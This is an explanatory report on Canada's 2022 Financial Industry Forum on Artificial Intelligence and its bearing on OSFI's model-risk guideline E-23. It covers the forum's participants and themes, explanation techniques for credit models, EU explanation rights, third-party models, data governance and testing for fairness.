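# The first Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI), 2022: origins, workshops and influence on Canadian bank regulation

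## Why the forum was convened, who took part and how it worked

The Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI) was a series of four workshops on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Canadian finance. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal agency that supervises Canada's banks, hosted it in 2022 with the Global Risk Institute (GRI), a research and education body in Toronto. They brought together banks, insurers, pension investors, academics and other public bodies. A joint report, OSFI's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes the discussions. Global Risk Institute (2023) announced it on 17 April 2023. Participants grouped their concerns under explainability, data, governance and ethics, which the hosts call the EDGE principles. A second forum, FIFAI II, followed in 2025.

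When the workshops took place, OSFI was preparing to rewrite Guideline E-23, which sets out how institutions should manage the models they rely on. The workshops produced no rules, but they matter for Canadian bank regulation because participants discussed several of the issues such a guideline has to cover.

### The two hosts, and model risk

OSFI is a prudential regulator, which means it focuses on whether institutions stay solvent and sound. Established in 1987, it is meant to protect depositors, policyholders, creditors and pension plan members while letting institutions compete and take reasonable risks. Its 2022–23 annual report counted 373 financial institutions and 1,180 pension plans under its supervision. Most of its funding comes from assessments on those institutions and plans. Other federal and provincial agencies handle consumer issues and the securities sector, which are outside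 OSFI's scope. This limit matters for AI because a lending model that treats some applicants unfairly may still make money.

OSFI prefers principles to detailed rules. *Developing Financial Sector Resilience in a Digital World*, its 2020 discussion paper on technology risk, explained this as a focus on good risk outcomes over formal compliance. For example, instead of prescribing a particular test for every credit model, OSFI might require banks to show that their models are sound. This gives institutions room to innovate, but they also have to guess what will satisfy a supervisor, so forum participants asked for both principles-based guidance and more advice on best practice.

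Financial industry leaders and the governments of Ontario and Canada founded GRI, the younger of the two hosts, in 2011, according to the Global Risk Institute. Greenwood (2012), in *Toronto's Global Risk Institute chooses board, launches CEO search*, traced the idea to the aftermath of the financial crisis, when the founders wanted to make use of Canadian banks' reputation for caution. GRI is a not-for-profit membership body, and Global Risk Institute's *Membership Based Organization* describes the members as financial institutions, governments and regulators. The members include banks, which OSFI, the other host, supervises. GRI had 45 members when the two hosts issued their joint news release on the forum, OSFI's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance requires specific safeguards*.

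Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong, misused or misunderstood. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in car loans and estimates its losses with a model fitted to data from ten years of steady employment. The model predicts that 1 per cent of the loans will default. The bank expects to lose 40 per cent of each defaulted loan, so it prices and reserves for a loss of $4 million. Unemployment then rises above any level in the data, and 5 per cent of the loans default. The loss is $20 million, and more if the resale value of cars also falls. The bank's arithmetic was correct, but it relied on the model in conditions that the data did not cover.

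Supervisors paid more attention to model risk after the 2008 financial crisis. The US Federal Reserve issued guidance on it in 2011, and OSFI issued Guideline E-23 in September 2017. Machine learning, the branch of AI that concerns lenders most, adds a difficulty because it builds a predictive model from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. OSFI warned in 2020 that subtle differences in the design or inputs of such models can produce unexpected or biased results, and that nobody may notice these results if the system is unsound.

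### From the 2017 guideline to the forum

OSFI had no single guideline on model risk for all the institutions it regulated. The 2017 version of E-23 applied only to banks and other deposit-taking institutions. Insurers had narrower guidelines, one on earthquake exposure and another on the internal models of property and casualty companies.

In September 2019 OSFI surveyed a selection of banks and insurers about their use of AI in modelling. In its 2020 paper it published only the kinds of risk that the answers pointed to, without figures. Some risks concerned the models (opacity, weak performance) or the data (quality, bias, privacy), and others concerned reputation, cyber security and dependence on outside suppliers. The firms also disagreed about what counted as a model. Some included chatbots and others did not, which affects whether a guideline on models applies to chatbots.

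The discussion paper itself came out on 15 September 2020. In it OSFI proposed three principles for AI:

- Soundness: a model should be accurate, reliable, auditable and fair by design.
- Explainability: people should be able to understand and describe how the model works, and to explain its results meaningfully to those concerned.
- Accountability: an institution should fold AI into its existing risk management and assign clear responsibilities for it.

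Fairness fits a little awkwardly into that scheme. OSFI conceded that it is primarily a matter of conduct, meaning how firms treat customers, but justified its own interest by the legal, compliance and reputational trouble that real or perceived unfairness can bring on an institution. Under this prudential reasoning, the harm discrimination does to a rejected applicant matters only insofar as it harms the bank.

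Four of the paper's questions dealt with AI. They asked whether the three principles captured the added risks (question 9), what difficulties institutions expected in assessing themselves against the principles (question 10), and what levels of explainability suit different uses and techniques (question 11). Question 12 was about reputational risk. By the December deadline, OSFI had received more than 50 submissions from financial institutions, industry associations, technology companies and consulting firms, among others (OSFI, 2021). Respondents broadly supported a principles-based, technology-neutral approach and wanted OSFI to use its existing guidance before adding more. The summary in OSFI's newsletter does not break down their answers to the four AI questions. Investment Executive, a trade publication, reported that OSFI planned revised guidance on models for 2022–2023.

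OSFI set out that plan in a May 2022 letter, *Proposed Revisions to Guideline E-23 on Model Risk Management*. It proposed to extend the guideline to insurers and federally regulated pension plans. OSFI acknowledged that professional standards already governed some of their models, but said E-23 was much broader. The guideline would also cover models used elsewhere in the business, in addition to those for calculating capital and managing risk, with stricter requirements for more important and complex models. OSFI asked for comments by 30 June 2022 and planned a consultation for March 2023, a final text by the end of that year and implementation by June 2024.

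The appendix to the letter is worth some attention, since it shows what OSFI already had in mind. It keeps the three principles of 2020 and fills them in:

- Under soundness, OSFI considered better tracking of where data come from, closer monitoring, attention to different types of bias, and contingency plans for a model that fails.
- Under accountability, it wanted legal and compliance staff involved alongside modellers, and it raised the opacity of products from outside suppliers.
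- Under explainability, it distinguished "local" from "global" explanations, that is, explanations of one decision from explanations of the whole model, and it tied the level required to the model's use and audience.

Much of this came up again in the forum's discussions. A passage in a later version of E-23 that matches the forum's report may therefore come from the letter, so the resemblance alone does not prove that the forum influenced E-23.

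Before the forum, OSFI had run surveys, studied selected institutions in detail, and talked separately with research centres and industry groups. The report's introduction says OSFI "recognized that an industry approach" to safe adoption was needed. The executive summary adds that the capabilities and use of models had outpaced regulation, and the conclusion mentions moving forward on best practices. These statements don't explain why the earlier methods had fallen short. One reason may have been that surveys and written submissions reach the regulator separately, while in a workshop a bank's model validator can hear how an insurer or an academic would answer the same question. The forum took up Question 11 of the discussion paper, on suitable levels of explainability, in nearly the same form.

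It is fairly clear that OSFI gained a wide range of views on AI while it was revising a guideline on models. The published record contains no comparable account of what GRI gained, though the forum fit GRI's stated purpose of bringing together industry, academia and government.

### The four workshops

Attendance was by invitation. The Rotman School of Management, the University of Toronto's business school, provided space. According to the report's foreword, participants listened to AI experts and to regulators from several countries, then debated what they had heard. In the first workshop they identified the areas most important to AI models. These became the four EDGE themes, which set the agenda for the later workshops and the structure of the report.

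The forum's themes drew heavily on the principles in OSFI's 2020 paper. Explainability carried over unchanged, and governance covered most of what OSFI had called accountability. Data and fairness had both been parts of soundness in 2020; the forum made data a separate theme and put fairness under ethics. Soundness, the most technical of the old principles, was no longer a separate theme, so questions such as whether a model stays accurate when conditions change had to fit under the others.

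The report's acknowledgements give special recognition to Romana Mizdrak, who headed risk quantification at OSFI, and Bruce Choy, who directed research at GRI. They also name Obim Okongwu of OSFI as the initiative's manager and Alexey Rubtsov as its coordinator. Rubtsov's roles show how close the hosts and the academics were. The report lists him as the coordinator, a GRI participant and a speaker from Toronto Metropolitan University, where he teaches financial mathematics. His biography in Global Risk Institute's *Financial Institutions Collaborating with Regulators, Government on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) also lists an earlier post at OSFI and a later one at the federal Department of Finance. Aschaiek's (2023) profile of Rubtsov for the university, *Steering ethical use of AI in Canada's financial sector*, credits OSFI with initiating the project.

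The forum's report and OSFI's *FIFAI II*, a later account that looks back on the first forum, give only the year 2022 for the workshops, so it is unclear whether the first one met before or after OSFI sent out its letter on E-23. The report's notes list the letter among the publications on AI regulation that participants explored, so it was probably in circulation before the forum ended.

The report divides the speakers into two groups. The twelve keynote speakers appear under these headings:

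| Subject | Keynote speakers |
|---|---|
| The future of AI | Stuart Davis (Scotiabank); Foteini Agrafioti (Royal Bank of Canada and its research arm, Borealis AI); Andrew Moore (Google Cloud) |
| Explainability | Alexander Wong (University of Waterloo); David Heike (JPMorgan Chase); Agus Sudjianto (Wells Fargo) |
| Data | Ima Okonny (Employment and Social Development Canada, a federal department) |
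| Governance | Donna Bales (Canadian RegTech Association); David Palmer (US Federal Reserve Board) |
| Ethics | Carole Piovesan (INQ Law) |
| Other jurisdictions | Oliver Carew (EY, formerly Bank of England); Qiang Zhang (Monetary Authority of Singapore) |

Zhang, of Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, contributed through an interview. Explainability had three keynote speakers, two of whom ran risk modelling or model risk at large American banks, and ethics had one, a lawyer. Eleven other speakers gave shorter talks. Mizdrak, Choy, Rubtsov and Ana Garcia of OSFI spoke for the organisers, and seven others gave what the report calls showcase presentations. The seven came from the banks CIBC and Royal Bank of Canada, the insurers Manulife and Sun Life, the Treasury Board Secretariat (which sets rules for the federal government's automated decisions), the Vector Institute for AI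 research, and Western University's Ivey Business School.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how British firms treat their customers, had recently run a similar exercise, the AI Public-Private Forum, and published its final report in 2022. The Canadian report cites that document twice, once in connection with a suggestion that datasets should carry something like the label on packaged food, but does not present the British forum as its model. Both forums brought officials and practitioners together for discussion. The British one had a conduct regulator as co-host, whereas neither host of the Toronto forum was responsible for protecting consumers.

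### Who was on the list

The participant list has 32 entries and 57 names, the same total that Aschaiek gives. Sorted by type of organisation, it looks like this:

| Type | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| OSFI | 10 | |
| Banks | 14 | BMO, Royal Bank of Canada, Scotiabank (3 each); CIBC, TD (2 each); Amex Bank of Canada |
| Other regulators, deposit insurer and central bank | 6 | Bank of Canada; Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation; the federal financial intelligence agency; Ontario's financial services and securities regulators; British Columbia's financial regulator |
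| Universities and research centres | 6 | University of Toronto, Vector Institute (2 each); Schwartz Reisman Institute; Western University |
| Insurers | 5 | Manulife (2); Intact; Northbridge; Sun Life |
| GRI | 4 | |
| Other federal bodies | 4 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2); Business Development Bank of Canada; Treasury Board Secretariat |
| Pension investors | 3 | OMERS (2); Canada Pension Plan Investment Board |
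| Advisory and venture firms | 3 | Antara Risk Management; RiverRun Ventures; one person formerly with Decca and McKinsey |
| Associations | 2 | Canadian Institute of Actuaries; Canadian RegTech Association |

Thirteen of the 23 speakers, including all twelve keynote speakers, are not on this list, so the report names 70 people in total.

Of the 57 participants, 20 came from public bodies and 22 from banks, insurers and pension investors. But OSFI alone sent ten people, more than three times as many as any bank, and the two hosts together supplied a quarter of the participants. A risk manager who spoke freely about the weaknesses of a bank's models did so in front of the bank's supervisor. This may have made participants less candid, although the foreword thanks them for their candour.

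The financial institutions on the list skew towards large banks. They include five of Canada's six biggest banks, all but National Bank of Canada, and no credit unions. The two pension investors are very large public ones, whereas OSFI was proposing to extend E-23 to federally regulated private pension plans. The executive summary mentions fintechs (young firms that sell financial technology), but the closest entries on the list are a trade association for regulatory technology and a venture firm. Participants discussed smaller institutions and their dependence on outside suppliers, but few people on the list could have spoken from experience of running a small institution.

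The participant list includes no consumer groups. It also omits the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada, the federal body that oversees how banks deal with their customers, although the agency and OSFI both sit on the committee through which federal authorities share supervisory information. Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, and the federal privacy and human rights commissioners are not listed either. The list does not show whether the hosts invited any of them. Conduct regulation was represented to some extent by the three provincial regulators, since provincial bodies sometimes combine prudential and conduct duties, according to the report.

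These gaps matter more for some of the four themes than for others. The participants were about as well qualified as anyone in the country to discuss how a large bank should govern its models. They were less well placed to discuss what a refused borrower deserves to be told, or which differences in treatment are unfair, because these questions concern people who had no organisation representing them at the workshops, only the institutions and their supervisors. By contrast, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence workshop* (2025) records that the agency co-hosted the second forum's workshop on consumer protection in November 2025 and that the guests included consumer advocacy groups.

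### How the report words agreement

The report quotes several speakers by name but never attributes a view to a named participant. It indicates how many participants held a view with words such as "all", "many", "several", "some" and "a few", and describes them as "divided" on one question. It gives no vote counts and does not break down the views by type of institution.

Views attributed to "all" participants are informative but tend to be modest, such as the view that the right level of explanation depends on several factors. The foreword calls only one message unanimous, the desire for collaboration across disciplines, which few people who accept an invitation to a multidisciplinary workshop would oppose. Views attributed to "many" are harder to interpret. Many participants said they would be comfortable with opaque models under sufficient controls, which reflects what the industry would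 like if most of them worked for banks, but hints at what a supervisor might accept if OSFI's ten participants were among them. A separate passage headed "Voice of the Regulators" helps a little by setting out what regulators thought about regulation, but the chapters on the four themes do not separate regulators' views from those of other participants. The organisers of the second forum gave participants a questionnaire at its first workshop, and OSFI published the percentages.

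According to a disclaimer near the front, the report reflects the views of speakers and participants and should not be read as guidance from OSFI or any other authority, "currently or in the future". Institutions therefore cannot breach the EDGE principles, and OSFI did not commit to adopting them. The hosts still meant people to use them. At a GRI session in June 2023, Mizdrak presented the principles as a consistent way for institutions to assess the risks and benefits of AI systems, and spoke of further guidance in the near future (Global Risk Institute, 2023). The report's executive summary ends with OSFI's plan to release a draft of an enhanced E-23 for public consultation later in 2023.

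## How far an AI model's decisions must be explained

Forum participants discussed five questions about explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its results. They asked what levels of explainability an AI system can have, what should determine the right level for a given use, and which methods can provide it and what risks those methods carry. They also asked how explainability relates to transparency more generally and what it contributes to trust.

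How much explanation an AI model's decision needs depends on who is asking. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know why. The bank's model validators want to know whether the model relied on sensible reasons, and OSFI wants to know whether the same model could misjudge thousands of other loans. In OSFI's *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, David Palmer of the US Federal Reserve Board similarly says that someone who reviews a model rigorously may need a different explanation from a consumer who can't get credit.

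### Four factors that set the level

All participants agreed that the right level depends on several factors. OSFI's report on the forum lists four:

- What needs explaining. This may be the weight of each input in one prediction, the workings of the whole model, or the part AI played in the decision, since a system may decide alone or only advise a person.
- Who needs the explanation. An account that satisfies a customer may be useless to a data scientist.
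- How material the use is, meaning how much harm or loss a wrong result could cause.
- How complex the model is. Institutions may be able to explain so little about some models that they should not use them for certain purposes.

The report puts chatbots among the uses that need less explanation. If a chatbot only answers questions about branch hours, the customer mainly needs to know that it is not a person. Little depends on a mistake, so the bank can accept a model whose workings nobody can trace. The example is dated, because many chatbots now run on large language models (LLMs), which can answer almost any question a customer types. If a customer asks whether they can defer a mortgage payment, a wrong answer may cost them money. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements,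 adds that an LLM may answer the same question differently each time, and that the reasoning it writes out may not reflect how it reached the answer.

A credit decision requires much more explanation. An applicant who is refused needs the main reasons, ideally including something they could change, while validators and supervisors need to understand the whole model. The use is highly material because a wrong refusal can deprive someone of a home and wrong approvals cost the bank money. Complexity is the only factor the bank controls, so the report recommends considering explainability before choosing a model.

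The list sets no thresholds, however, so two banks could apply it to the same credit model and disagree about whether the model is too complex.

### How the explanations work

A data scientist may be able to explain why the bank refused one applicant (a local explanation) but not how the model treats all applicants (a global explanation).

Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning people can read their workings directly. A small decision tree might refuse a loan to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income and who missed a payment in the past year. People can see how this rule works in general and why it led to a particular applicant's refusal. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it produced a given result. For such opaque, or "black-box",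 models, institutions rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate technique produces after the model has given its result.

One such technique, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, with a little more income in one and a little less debt in another, and runs the black-box model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real file. If the simple model's score falls sharply as debt rises, LIME lists debt as an important factor. The simple model is meant to hold only for applicants very similar to this one.

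Shapley additive explanations (SHAP) use a method from game theory. The technique treats the inputs as players who join a game one at a time, and averages what each adds over every possible order of joining, as *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) explains. Suppose a model scores a loan at 0.50 with no information about the applicant, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.55 with both. Two orders are possible:

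| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.175 | −0.125 |

Income therefore contributes +0.175 and debt −0.125. Their sum is +0.05, the difference between 0.50 and 0.55. SHAP contributions always add up in this way, so they account for the whole score.

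A model usually can't run with debt missing, so the software substitutes values from other applicants, and the contributions depend on which applicants it uses. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software often has to estimate the contributions. If the bank requires a score of 0.60, the contributions show the applicant that debt lowered the score by 0.125, but not how much debt to repay. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15 per cent lower.

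Research cited in OSFI's report found that the explanation techniques LIME and SHAP can miss bias in a model. Different techniques can also give different explanations for the same prediction, so the report suggests validating the explanation technique as well as the model. This is hard because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, experts have no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a small change in the input can drastically alter the explanation.

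### Interpretable or opaque models

Participants disagreed about how to handle a possible trade-off between interpretability and performance. Some preferred inherently interpretable models and favoured spending time and money on better data. Several thought that, with much better data, such models could perform about as well as black-box models.

The report backs them by citing Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who disputes the common belief that more complex models are more accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that explaining black boxes after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that people should design interpretable models instead. Rudin also proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable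 model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), such a rule would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions.

In the credit case, this would mean a points table or a small tree. A loan officer could tell the applicant which rule led to the refusal, and a validator could check every rule. The evidence is mixed on how much accuracy the bank would lose. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used data from the online lender Lending Club and found that interpretable models with only 10 inputs performed about as well as a black box. They chose the inputs by running SHAP on a black box, so post-hoc techniques can also help build interpretable models.

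Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, did find that a neural network outperformed an interpretable model on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Alcarva compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The neural network reached 0.792 and the interpretable model 0.734, so the network would rank about six more pairs in every hundred correctly. That could be worth a lot to a large lender. But the interpretable model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, and a more flexible one, like those Schwartz and colleagues tested, might have closed some of the gap.

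Interpretable models such as rule lists and decision trees also get harder to follow as they grow, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can only understand about seven rules or nodes. A loan officer would get little help from a tree with 400 branches, even though it is interpretable in principle.

Other participants were comfortable with high-performing opaque models and post-hoc explanations. The bank would then keep its more accurate ranking and tell the applicant that debt was the main reason for the refusal, but it can't be sure that's true. If SHAP points to debt and LIME points to a short credit history, the applicant might pay off the debt and be refused again. In the United States, a lender with two conflicting explanations also doesn't know which one complies with the law. According to *Navigating Disagreement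 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), lenders there must state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and those that use a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

Many participants would accept less explainable models if controls kept them within a boundary set in advance. The report gives no example, but a bank might let a credit model decide only on loans below $25,000 to applicants similar to those in its training data, and send the rest to a loan officer. This would limit the bank's potential losses, which are a prudential regulator's main concern. But an applicant refused a $10,000 loan still wouldn't know why, so the bank would still need some way to explain its decisions.

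Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could waive part of their explainability standards for a complex model that falls slightly short of them, if it is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The institution would have to test the model's stability often, have people oversee it, and install circuit breakers that stop it in extreme conditions. If such a model calculates how much capital a bank must hold, regulators might allow it only for certain risks or set a stricter minimum on its results. They cite the forum's report for the opposing view that complex models may not always predict better.

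Like Rudin's proposal, this one puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use a complex model. The two differ mainly in how often they would find such a model justified. For consumer credit, a lender has good reason to start with an interpretable model and switch only if a complex one proves clearly better, because applicants and validators both need reasons they can rely on.

Bank executives may be less cautious. In a mid-2026 FT Longitude survey of 300 of them in 31 countries, 63 per cent said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. Only 18 per cent said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the survey.

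### What to tell customers

Participants agreed that the detail in a disclosure should depend on the use and its risk. According to OSFI's report, explaining decisions to the customers they affect is best practice and, in some places, a legal duty. Participants also generally agreed that customers should know when they are dealing with AI. They suggested that disclosures should be concise, in plain language and suited to their audience, with examples and recommendations where appropriate. For instance, a bank might tell a refused applicant that debt payments take up 45 per cent of their income and that it would have approved the loan at 38 per cent.

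The report warns against disclosing too much. Details that look harmless could help someone attack a bank's systems. An attacker with access to the training data could contaminate it so that the model learns the wrong patterns, and competitors could copy a valuable design. These risks mostly come from revealing how the bank built its model. An applicant can do little damage by knowing that debt was the main reason for a decision, so the risks do little to justify withholding reasons from customers.

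An explanation can also reduce a customer's trust in the bank if the customer disagrees with the reason or can't understand it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations often amount to a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender complies on paper but tells the consumer nothing useful. In one example, an explanation attributes 40 per cent of a rejection to the applicant's age of 55, which describes the calculation but doesn't show that the lender was entitled to count age. Górski therefore wants lenders to justify their decisions on legal grounds as well as describe how the model reached them.

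The matter also remains unsettled in the United States, despite American rules on stating reasons. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the federal bank regulator's AI guidance ignores the risks of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### The right to an explanation in EU law

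According to OSFI's report, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a "right to explanation" for all decisions by automated systems. That claim was too strong in April 2023. The GDPR's articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the passage about obtaining an explanation is in the preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that scholars disputed for years whether this wording created a right at all.

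The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled that point in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

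The judges held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced that result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

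The right exists, but the forum's report overstates its reach. It applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision involving a loan officer may therefore fall outside it. But according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Westphal (2025) reported in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that another case on the scope of these limits, from a dispute over an online retailer's risk scoring, was on its way to the CJEU.

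A newer EU directive on consumer credit goes further. Górski notes that Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear explanation of how the lender assessed them whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. An applicant can therefore ask for an explanation even if a person made the final decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

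### Models from outside suppliers

Banks can't properly explain a third-party model, one that they buy or license from an outside supplier, if the supplier keeps its workings secret. Participants discussed five ways to deal with this, and OSFI's report records objections to three of them:

| Option | Objection in the report |
|---|---|
| Put explainability requirements into purchasing terms | Suppliers would refuse unless all institutions expected the same |
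| Have an independent body certify models | No established framework exists, and a blanket approval doesn't suit models tailored to different uses; the certifier could become a monopoly, or the quality of certification could fall |
| Disclose information to the regulator case by case | None |
| Adopt consistent industry standards, similar to ISO accreditation | Meeting them would not guarantee regulatory approval |
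| Build models in-house | None |

Participants agreed that institutions could adopt industry standards in place of compulsory certification. Only a few advised avoiding third-party models whenever possible.

Disclosure to the regulator resembles the CJEU's approach to trade secrets. A supervisor could check the model without exposing it to competitors, but the bank would still have little to tell a refused applicant. Supervisors would also need staff who can assess the disclosures, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training them is not trivial.

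A large bank can realistically build its own credit model, but firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own LLMs. Many will therefore use models they only partly understand. In a 2024 British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents said that third-party models left them with only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used.

Regulators differ on how much understanding of a model is enough. Among the guidelines that the paper reviews, the American one lets banks rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how outputs respond to changed inputs. The Japanese one accepts validation based on the best available information, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want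 to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

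## What data may be used and how fairness can be tested

A bank can accurately explain why it refused a customer and still have made a bad decision, because its data were wrong or its model disadvantages a group of customers. Forum participants discussed these problems under two of their themes, data and ethics.

On data, they asked how variety in data affects its quality and what new difficulties AI creates for data governance (the rules and responsibilities for looking after data). They also asked how to handle risks from outside suppliers and why institutions struggle to align their data and business strategies. On ethics, they asked how AI ethics relates to law, what views there were on regulatory guidance about it, and what makes it hard to address. They also asked whether fairness has a universal definition and whether a biased model is necessarily bad.

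Participants got further on data than on ethics. According to OSFI's report, this was because institutions had dealt with data for a long time, whereas ethics had become prominent more recently.

### Errors, versions and silos

AI models can learn from text and images as well as tables of transactions, but free text is harder to check. A customer who complains about "the service" on a feedback form may mean the branch or the app. Numbers can be ambiguous too. The "notional amount" of a derivative, the sum on which its payments depend, may be the original figure in one dataset and a figure adjusted for exchange rates in another. If one team labels a loan as defaulted after 30 days without payment and another after 90, a model trained on both datasets learns from contradictory examples.

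Developers may also retrain a model many times on changing data. Unless the bank records which version of the data it used, its validators may be unable to work out a year later why the model refused someone. For systems that react to live data feeds, OSFI's report recommends keeping a person involved and having an offline model ready in case the live one behaves unexpectedly.

Much of a financial institution's data sits in silos, separate systems that different departments run. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud told the forum that Google had to integrate thousands of databases for a tool it was building to detect money laundering. Integration helps because a launderer might move money through a chequing account, a credit card and a brokerage account, and each movement could look ordinary in a system that covers only one of them. But the need to integrate so much data also means that AI tools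 that work well at technology companies may be much harder to deploy in finance.

Ima Okonny, chief data officer at Employment and Social Development Canada, urged participants to think about data before models. This is good advice for most of these problems, since an algorithm cannot determine which definition of default a team intended. But the benefits of better data are hard to quantify, and participants noted that institutions may favour projects that produce benefits sooner.

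### Data from outside suppliers and synthetic data

Institutions also buy data, which they can't easily check. A bank may not know whether its supplier collected the data properly, and if the supplier suffers a breach, it may be unclear how much responsibility the bank bears. Participants suggested requirements for suppliers, such as confirming that the people described in the data had consented.

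Forum participants generally agreed that regulators should be very clear about which types of third-party data institutions may use and how much checking each type requires. This is more prescriptive than the principles-based approach they favoured elsewhere. An institution can probably judge its own models better than data whose origins it doesn't know, so firm rules are more useful for third-party data.

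One proposal was a "nutritional label" for datasets, showing when, how and why the data were collected. Suppose a lender buys mobile phone payment records, and the label shows that a phone company collected them in 2019 for marketing. The lender would know that the records are old and that customers may never have expected them to affect a loan. The label is only as reliable as the supplier who fills it in, so the lender would still need to do some checks itself.

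Participants also discussed open banking, in which customers let other firms use their account data. This gives more firms access to personal information and makes it harder to tell who is accountable for that information, but larger datasets could help institutions detect bias and improve their models.

Synthetic data, which a computer generates, could help where real data are scarce or private. Stuart Davis of Scotiabank pointed out that banks can't always give real data to their partners and could share synthetic data instead. A bank with few records of recent immigrants might also generate synthetic ones, so that its model doesn't learn almost entirely from other customers. But synthetic records may not reproduce the complexity of real life, and a model trained on them may perform poorly. If the bank generates them from the few real records it has, they may also repeat whatever is unusual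 or unfair about those records. Participants thought research on using synthetic data to correct bias was at an early stage.

### Fairness through unawareness

The hardest ethical question before the forum was whether lenders should collect protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, to test for bias. The executive summary of OSFI's report describes the current approach as "fairness through unawareness", in which institutions don't use certain attributes in decisions and may not even collect them. A model can't directly penalise applicants for their ethnicity if that isn't in its data, but it can do so indirectly through a proxy, which is another input correlated with ethnicity.

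Suppose a lender rejects everyone from certain postcodes, approves everyone else and never records which group an applicant belongs to.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Living in the rejected postcodes | 20 | 70 |
| Approved | 80 (80%) | 30 (30%) |

The lender's records show only that it approved 110 of 200 applicants, or 55 per cent. It can't measure the gap between the two groups' approval rates, 80 and 30 per cent, without knowing or at least estimating who belongs to each group. It also can't simply delete every proxy, because employers, shopping habits and many other inputs may also reveal group membership, and removing them all could leave too little data for an accurate model. OSFI's report leaves each institution to resolve this dilemma according to its ethical values.

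### Testing with protected attributes

Alternatively, a lender can record the attributes and compare the model's results across groups. If it finds an unfair gap, it can change the model or build separate models for different groups.

There are serious objections to banks collecting data on customers' ethnicity or religion to test for fairness. A bank could leak or misuse the data, and several jurisdictions don't permit lenders to collect it. An independent body could run the tests instead, but it would also need access to the data, and it would be harder to say who was accountable for the results.

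Participants agreed that the culture needed to change so that people would see collecting these attributes as a way to help evaluate models, not as a threat to disadvantaged groups. But they did not recommend that lenders start collecting them, and the report calls the matter an area for further exploration. The participant list included no consumer groups, so this agreement is little evidence about whether customers would trust a bank with the information.

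There is some evidence that unawareness can increase discrimination. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) simulated different legal regimes using public data from a global online lender. They found that banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced the lender's profits. Stephanie Kelley, one of the researchers, also presented at the forum.

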